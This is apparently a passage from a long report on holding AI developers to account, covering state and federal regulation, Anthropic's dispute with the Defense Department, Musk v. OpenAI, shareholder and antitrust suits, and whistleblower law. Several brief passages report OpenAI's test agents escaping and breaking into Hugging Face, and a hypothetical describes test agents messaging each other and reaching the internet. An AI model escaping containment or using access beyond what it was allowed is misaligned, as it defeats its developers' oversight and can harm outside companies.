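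A self-regulatory framework can spread good practices quickly, because companies do not have to wait for legislation. But the people it restrains can usually change it, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's own rules. State consumer law partly makes up for this, since a company that publicly adopts a standard and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers.

The federal government has also tried to remove state rules written specifically for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

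Supporters of a single national standard argue that developers can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules for one model. The concern is reasonable, particularly for smaller companies. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, there will be fewer rules and still no national standard. So far, the states have done most of the work of holding OpenAI to account.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much stronger federal powers in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

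David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that new competitors cannot afford. Anthropic would have an obvious interest in such rules, and it employs many of the experts whom a regulator would consult. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a serious risk for a company to accept if it only wants protection from competitors. Sacks's objection is strongest if large developers help decide which tests a model must pass. It would be weaker if an independent agency set the tests and the rules covered only companies spending very large sums on training.

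A power to block training, unlike a veto over releases, might have helped prevent the Hugging Face incident. But officials would have needed information in June or early July that some of OpenAI's own responders did not have.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

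The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. This is a serious argument, because voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's managers. Amodei replied that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from scattered data that the government may legally buy.

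Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created this label mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The label meant that companies that supply the military might also have to stop using Claude in that work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

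Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that officials had illegally punished it for expressing its views. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label imposed under the other statute while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a war. Neither ruling settled whether the label was lawful.

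After the two rulings, other federal agencies could work with Anthropic again, but the Defense Department could keep it out of military contracts. The government, like any customer, may buy from someone else when it dislikes a supplier's terms. The harder legal question was whether it could also treat the supplier as a security threat.

The case also complicates the argument for relying on governments when internal checks are weak, because the government wanted to remove a limit on use that Anthropic's managers were defending. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gave its directors legal protection to turn down the money, but a company with fewer other customers might have given in. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department, so the department did not have to go without a leading developer's models.

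### What governments can obtain, and how late

Unlike a company's board, a government can compel evidence from former employees and outside suppliers, and it can win money for victims. A court order still binds the company after its directors and managers change, and a ruling against one developer can influence all the others. At a company under founder control, such as SpaceX, a government may be the only body that can impose any of this against the founder's wishes.

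But a board can act sooner than a government. If OpenAI's directors had known of the first escape in May, they could have halted the tests without a subpoena or a judge. Bonta announced his investigation about eight weeks after the break-in ended, and sued after eighteen. By the time the investigation became public, OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run.

Courts can move faster when someone sues. Anthropic obtained its injunction within four weeks of Hegseth's announcement. It knew immediately what the government had done and had strong reason to sue. People at risk from an internal test usually do not know it is happening, so nobody outside the company can ask a judge to stop it.

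## Musk v. OpenAI and who is allowed to sue

A court can hold an AI developer to account only if somebody with standing sues in time. Elon Musk persuaded a federal judge that a donor could take OpenAI to trial on a claim that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, but he lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promises. Few others could bring the same claim, and several of them have little reason to.

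### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. This included quarterly payments of $5 million in the first two years and $12.7 million of office rent, which he kept paying for more than two years after leaving the board in February 2018.

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier case in a state court. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The main one was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. His other claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants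 had kept benefits they had no right to keep.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. To prove this, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach and gave substantial help.

Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Musk would not have received any of this money, but he owned a competitor, and a complete victory would have undone a restructuring that two attorneys general had accepted less than seven months before the verdict.

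### How a donor got standing

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended that right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a gift for a medical professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles, had accepted without hiring anyone qualified to fill the post.

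OpenAI argued that these cases did not help Musk. It relied on the 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which excluded donors from suing. The 2012 edition allows donors to sue, but OpenAI's lawyers said California had never adopted that change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), citing several California courts that have relied on the newer edition.

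OpenAI also objected that Musk had given much of the money indirectly, through donor-advised funds. These are accounts run by financial firms, which legally own the money once a donor pays it in. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk still had enough of an interest to sue, because he had advised the funds to support OpenAI and they had done so. Otherwise, she reasoned, many charitable gifts would become much harder to enforce.

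Musk had standing to sue, but he still had to prove that a trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because she considered whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor has no more control over a nonprofit's choices than a parent has over a grown child's career.

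The ruling on standing is encouraging for large donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of state law. California courts do not have to follow it, and no appeals court is known to have reviewed it. It also does little for people who contributed work rather than money to OpenAI. Twelve former employees filed a brief in April 2025 arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but they probably could not have brought the case themselves.

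### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 with a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict Gonzalez Rogers was free to reject. On 18 May the jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

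The jury stopped at the first question on its form, so it did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. The evidence against him was strong. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that the breach was complete only when Microsoft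 invested $10 billion in 2023.

Gradual change makes a charity's promises hard to enforce. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that investors' profits were capped. By the time the full extent of the change was obvious, the deadline for challenging its first steps had passed. But Musk had far better access to information than most donors, and the court had good grounds to conclude that he could have sued sooner.

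Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told Daily Journal that it was "a substantive one", because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. An appeal would be difficult, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict, because the date on which Musk learned of a breach is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts overturn such findings only when they are clearly wrong. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge had misstated the law on when the three years began.

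Part of the case is also still open. The judge had set aside Musk's claims that OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft broke antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. In July Musk won an order that could lead to the court considering those claims, although Swift and Wilts (2026) note in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the judge has been sceptical. As of early December, no appeal court is known to have ruled on the May verdict. Appeals normally wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, so the antitrust claims may delay an appeal.

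### What the trial brought out

OpenAI was a private company throughout the case and did not have to publish most of what the public learned from it. Musk's lawyers could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Some of the testimony concerned the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. The chair of the safety committee also testified about models the committee had delayed.

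The most personal documents were Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. In another entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was now worth about $30 billion.

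A jury could read the notes as proof that Brockman knew he was misleading Musk, or as the worries of someone who had not made up his mind. OpenAI did not announce its for-profit arm until sixteen months later, and it kept the nonprofit in control.

Documents about the later structure are more useful for judging OpenAI's governance. A witness speaking for the company said that after OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The same witness put the overall profit cap at more than $250 billion, which investors had to receive before the nonprofit got any of the remaining profit. In 2019, Altman had told Musk that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". In February 2022, nearly three years before OpenAI announced its plan to end the nonprofit's control, Altman was sharing restructuring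 plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

Microsoft executives also had doubts. When Altman described a new commercial venture in 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wondered whether OpenAI's large donors knew of it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to notes from a 2020 meeting, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning", apparently a reference to OpenAI.

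Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" document after two weeks of testimony. That fairly describes the dispute over what OpenAI had promised Musk. But outsiders could learn much more from the documents in the case than from anything OpenAI had published about how the nonprofit lost its staff, its technology and most of its practical influence.

A trial is still an unreliable way to inform the public. Each side chooses evidence that helps it win, and the judge let the parties keep some documents sealed. She also repeatedly stopped the lawyers from offering evidence about AI safety and would not let them answer jurors' questions about it. She explained that the case concerned a charitable trust and that harm to humanity would need a separate trial.

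Suing exposed Musk to questioning under oath as well. When asked whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, he answered "partly" and called the practice standard. The risk of such questions may discourage other AI companies from suing a competitor, even when they know more about its conduct than any other outsider.

### Other routes to court

Someone who believes that an AI developer has abandoned its mission could try at least five other routes.

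| Who sues | Main hurdle | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Nobody can make the official sue | California declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 |
| Director of the charity | Must have a board seat when the case begins | *Holt* (1964), in which trustees sued their colleagues over a college's purpose |
| Shareholder of a PBC | Must own 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed | No court is known to have found that directors failed to balance the interests |
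| Shareholder alleging failed oversight | Must show that directors acted in bad faith | Meta's directors settled a privacy case for $190 million |
| Investor misled by a prospectus | Must show a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Facebook settled a suit over its 2012 listing for $35 million |

An attorney general has the broadest powers and the most time to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state would not necessarily lose for suing too late, as Musk did. Attorney General Rob Bonta could also give a private person permission to sue in the state's name. But he accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and a judge would want to know what had changed. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under consumer and nuisance law rather than charitable trust law.

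A director of OpenAI's nonprofit would know far more than a donor and would not need to own anything to sue. Gonzalez Rogers held that California's charity statute, which lets directors sue, applies to OpenAI even though it is incorporated in Delaware. In *Holt*, an encouraging precedent, a majority of a college's trustees wanted to switch the college from osteopathy to conventional medicine, and the court let a minority of them challenge the plan as a breach of trust. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would be a suit by Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, if the other directors voted to give up the Foundation's control of the company.

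The weakness of this route is that directors have to sue while they are still on the board. Colleagues can't end a suit by voting the plaintiff out, but a director who resigns before suing probably loses the right to sue. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats in November 2023 without suing. A director would also have to accuse close colleagues of breaching their duty, possibly at personal expense.

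At a PBC, the shareholders who can sue often have the least reason to. Suing OpenAI takes a 2% stake, which was worth about $17 billion when the company was valued at $852 billion. Microsoft holds well over 2% but profits from OpenAI's growth. The Foundation also holds enough to sue, but it can replace the directors instead. At Anthropic, even a small fund could sue since the November listing, but the court would still apply a lenient test to the directors' decisions.

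Meta shareholders alleged that directors had let Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, and they wanted the directors and executives to reimburse the company for billions of dollars in fines and costs. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025. The privacy order strengthened the oversight claim because it made the alleged failure a matter of legal risk, not business risk. If California wins an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models, directors who ignored violations of it would be much more exposed than directors who approved a risky test today. But any damages would go to OpenAI, not to the people its agents had harmed.

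Investors have their strongest rights just after a stock-market listing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had misdescribed its safety testing, and the shares fell 10% below their $83 offer price when the truth came out. Investors who had bought all 1.127 billion shares and still held them could claim up to about $9.4 billion, minus any part of the loss that Anthropic could show had other causes. No such suit against Anthropic is known.

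This threat gives companies a strong reason to describe their governance accurately, but it doesn't require them to govern well. A developer that warns investors that its safety committee may fail is largely protected if the committee does. SpaceX's shareholders have also given up class actions, so small investors would have to pay for their own lawyers.

A jury found against Musk in a class action by investors who said he had tried to manipulate Twitter's share price before he bought the company. Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026) reports that a judge mostly upheld the verdict and that Musk gave notice of appeal in August 2026. The case concerned his conduct before a takeover rather than a prospectus, but it suggests that investors who can show a financial loss and share the cost of a lawsuit have a better chance against a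 powerful founder than people with a complaint about a company's mission.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge controlling shareholders and to inspect company records. Several companies, including Musk's Tesla and SpaceX, had already left for other states, and legislators wanted to keep others from leaving.

The first change concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Courts used to require proof that such a deal was fair unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now either approval is enough, as long as those who give it know the important facts. Both are still required when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. Controlling shareholders also no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care.

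The new definition of a controlling shareholder includes anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors. It therefore probably covers the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, even if they own few shares or only one. If OpenAI Group paid the Foundation to give up its Class N stock, and a committee of at least two disinterested directors approved the payment in good faith, other shareholders could hardly challenge it. The attorneys general could still sue the Foundation's directors, because the amendments do not change the duty that directors of a charity owe to the charity's purpose.

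The second change may matter more for safety. Under the amendments, before they sue, shareholders can generally inspect only formal documents, such as board minutes, papers the directors received and recent financial statements. They can obtain other records only in narrow circumstances, for example if the company kept no minutes, or if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

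Under these rules, a shareholder would probably not have seen Brockman's notes, Scott's email, or the June 2026 messages among OpenAI's security staff before suing. Minutes that never mention a serious danger could still help a plaintiff argue that the board had no system for monitoring it, as happened in the Blue Bell ice cream case. But they would not help prove that directors heard of the danger informally and ignored it.

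Supporters of the change argue that lawyers made broad demands for emails in search of possible claims, at great expense to companies. That was a real problem, but the new limits also reward boards that keep sensitive discussions out of their formal papers.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

Private plaintiffs can also sue AI developers for being too cautious. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that by publicly supporting slower AI development, the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement not to compete.

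The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Several executives can express the same opinion without making one, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. The case would be much stronger if the developers had privately agreed on dates or limits for training their models.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress, not the industry, should decide whether competition is too dangerous. AI developers could argue that a narrow agreement on testing differs from a ban on price competition, but no court is known to have accepted that argument for AI.

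The Associated Press reported in September that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a limited antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure developers about the government's intentions, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses.

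Another case suggests such plaintiffs may struggle. ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the case to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Even a weak antitrust claim can influence developers while it is pending. If developers agree to slow down, subscribers can argue that they are getting a worse product for their monthly fee, a familiar kind of financial loss. People who might be injured by a dangerous model next year have lost nothing yet and usually cannot sue to stop its release. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to warn against coordinating with competitors on safety. The developer can still slow down alone, at the risk of losing customers, or ask Congress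 to require all developers to slow down.

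## Employees: collective pressure, disclosure and legal protection

Engineers who build a dangerous model can object while there is still time to fix it, whereas the people it puts at risk usually can't sue until it has hurt them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful employees can be when they got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Since then, employees of several developers have pressed for more caution, mostly through open letters and with mixed results. An employee who speaks up alone takes a greater risk, because the law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous AI practices are still legal.

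### Where employees' influence comes from

Few people know how to build the most capable models, and competitors want to hire them. Employees also work with new systems months before the public does, so they may learn of a failed test or a missing safeguard before the company's directors do, and long before an attorney general could.

Employees can lose money by using this influence. Developers often pay staff partly in shares that they earn gradually by staying, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves loses the unvested shares, and even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell without its help. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to discuss unreleased work with outsiders. A public warning can also hurt colleagues, who may be friends and own the same shares.

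Automation could weaken employees' bargaining power. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If models take over most engineering, a developer might survive a walkout that would have ruined it in 2023. The remaining staff would still know what the models can do, even if they had lost their bargaining power.

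### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned as pay. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake. The agreement also barred signatories from disclosing that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

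Within days of the first press reports, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them it would not take back their vested shares. Altman said the company had never actually done so. But the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because each departing employee had to decide whether to risk losing their shares. Kokotajlo kept his equity because of the publicity, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered him little help.

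### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

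The letter asked developers for four promises: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other methods have failed. No leading developer is known to have accepted all four. California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel, but the reports go to the company itself. The state's law does not expressly protect employees who go public.

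### Appeals over OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees took their concerns to a court and to state officials with legal power over the company. Twelve of them asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people signed the Not For Private Gain coalition's first letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Nine of the signatories were former OpenAI employees, including five who had joined the brief. The signatories asked the two officials to make OpenAI explain how its plan served the charity's mission, and to keep the nonprofit in control.

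OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "will be strengthened" and said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The letter's organisers answered that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked there (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May, 12 days after the letter appeared. The attorneys general had been reviewing the plan for months, so the former employees were not solely responsible for the decision. But they could testify that the nonprofit structure had helped persuade them to join OpenAI, which made it harder for the company to present that structure as a technicality. This letter came closer to succeeding than any of the others, probably because its recipients could block the plan.

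### Protests over military work

Google employees won a similar victory in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it withdrew the promise. The employees had persuaded Google to adopt the policy but had no power to stop managers from changing it.

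Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in early 2026, during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, and Google was reportedly negotiating too. It is unclear whether the letter affected the terms of any contract.

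By 2026, refusing put more of a developer's business at risk than it had in 2018, when Google gave up one contract. A developer that refused could expect the government to cut it off from other customers as well, as it had tried to do to Anthropic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total later passed 1,300.

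The request was a single sentence, which SmarterX, an AI training company, quotes in full. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories wanted the tools to be ready if a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

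Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Executives could sign the letter without changing any plans because it contained no requests to developers. It is better evidence that staff and managers agreed government help was needed than that employees were restraining their employers.

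There is no public sign that the US government has backed such an effort. President Trump's framework that autumn left the industry to regulate itself.

### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, either to a government agency or to someone senior at the company. That protection was of limited use in AI while few laws applied to dangerous models. Since January 2026, SB 53, the state's law on leading AI developers, has given employees more breaches to report. Any employee can now report, for example, that a large developer is ignoring its published safety framework or has misled the public about catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

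SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include some deaths and injuries caused by a loss of control. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide which. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

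The danger must be very large. The definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* require a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't protect an employee who foresees a cyberattack directed by a human criminal, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

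California's AI law also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, as nuclear tests in Nevada were. This part of the law doesn't protect staff who worry about a legal military use of their models.

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent this. OpenAI therefore could not use an agreement like those of 2024 to stop a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general. The statutory section does not mention reports to journalists or the public.

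Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) says they must give each person who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must also share reports and responses with officers and directors who are not accused in them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

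At OpenAI, this channel could help the Foundation's safety committee, because its chair receives any safety information the company's directors get. But a quarterly report can come too late. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face about six weeks after an internal team first noticed them misbehaving in late May.

If the company punishes a covered employee, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can intervene before trial and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a two-hundredth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Possible damages are therefore a much stronger deterrent than the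 fine.

### Europe's channel and the bills in Congress

In November 2025, the EU opened its own channel for reporting suspected breaches of its AI Act. It is open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can anonymously send documents to the EU's AI Office and answer its follow-up questions, as the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The channel covers more people than SB 53 does, but it does not cover dangers that are lawful.

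For about the first eight months of the EU's AI whistleblower tool, people could report to the AI Office but had no legal protection if their employer retaliated. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that this protection was to begin only in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably find European employment protection hard to enforce against an American employer.

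No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector AI employees. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. They could report it to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Anyone who faced retaliation from an employer could get their job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It went to a committee the same day and had made no further progress by June 2026.

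That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The protections will become law this way only if that text includes them and the bill is enacted.

A House draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers, but it would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Whistleblower groups had already rejected such a trade. Transparency International U.S.'s *Whistleblower Coalition Letter* (2025) argues that protection is worth less if the conduct an employee reports is no longer illegal. The employee might keep the job, but no official would have clear power to act on the warning.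 The draft's sponsors could reply that it would replace state rules with national ones on audits, incident reports and safety plans, so the value of the trade would depend on how strict the national rules were.

### An engineer who sees a lawful danger

Suppose an engineer at Tern Labs, the hypothetical developer, notices that AI agents in a security test are leaving each other messages and have got onto the internet. She fears they will break into other companies' systems. Her manager considers the risk acceptable and lets the test continue, and no law forbids this.

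| Law | Does it protect her warning? | Whom can she tell? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No, because nothing illegal has happened | A government agency or a superior | Yes |
| SB 53 | Only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague who can investigate | Yes |
| EU rules | Only if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
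| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior | No |

She is probably a covered employee if her job is to respond to security alerts, but probably not if she works on Tern's billing software and saw the messages by chance. She also needs reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe. SB 53 does not protect her warning if she thinks the agents will steal another company's code and cause $20 million of damage.

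She could instead check whether Tern has broken a published commitment. If its safety framework commits it to stopping any test in which agents get online, continuing such a test may breach SB 53, and any employee could report that. If Tern has committed only to "appropriate measures", she would find it much harder to show a breach. A developer that publishes vaguer commitments therefore also leaves its staff less protected.

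It might be risky for a Tern employee to write to the charity that controls Tern. The charity's directors are not her colleagues, and Tern could argue that they also have no authority over her, so they are not among the people she can safely tell. An OpenAI employee who wrote directly to the Foundation's safety committee could face the same argument.

Even if the law protects her, the attorney general may not be able to stop the test. The Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene when nobody has broken the law. He might argue that the test is a public nuisance, as California did against OpenAI, but California filed that lawsuit four months after the break-in. A newspaper story might stop the test within a day, but SB 53 would not expressly protect her for talking to a reporter.

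### Developers' own policies

Companies can promise their staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy provides an anonymous hotline and covers a wide range of misconduct. That same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement agreement would prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly.

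OpenAI's channel had the wider scope, and Anthropic's promise about public criticism went further than California's law does now. Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

### Employees who lost their jobs

The most detailed recent retaliation claim comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the lawsuit in California in June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that he began warning in December 2024 that xAI was neglecting safety, and later warned that Grok might help people build bombs or biological weapons. It also alleges that in August 2025 he sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly told staff that "AI safety is useless".

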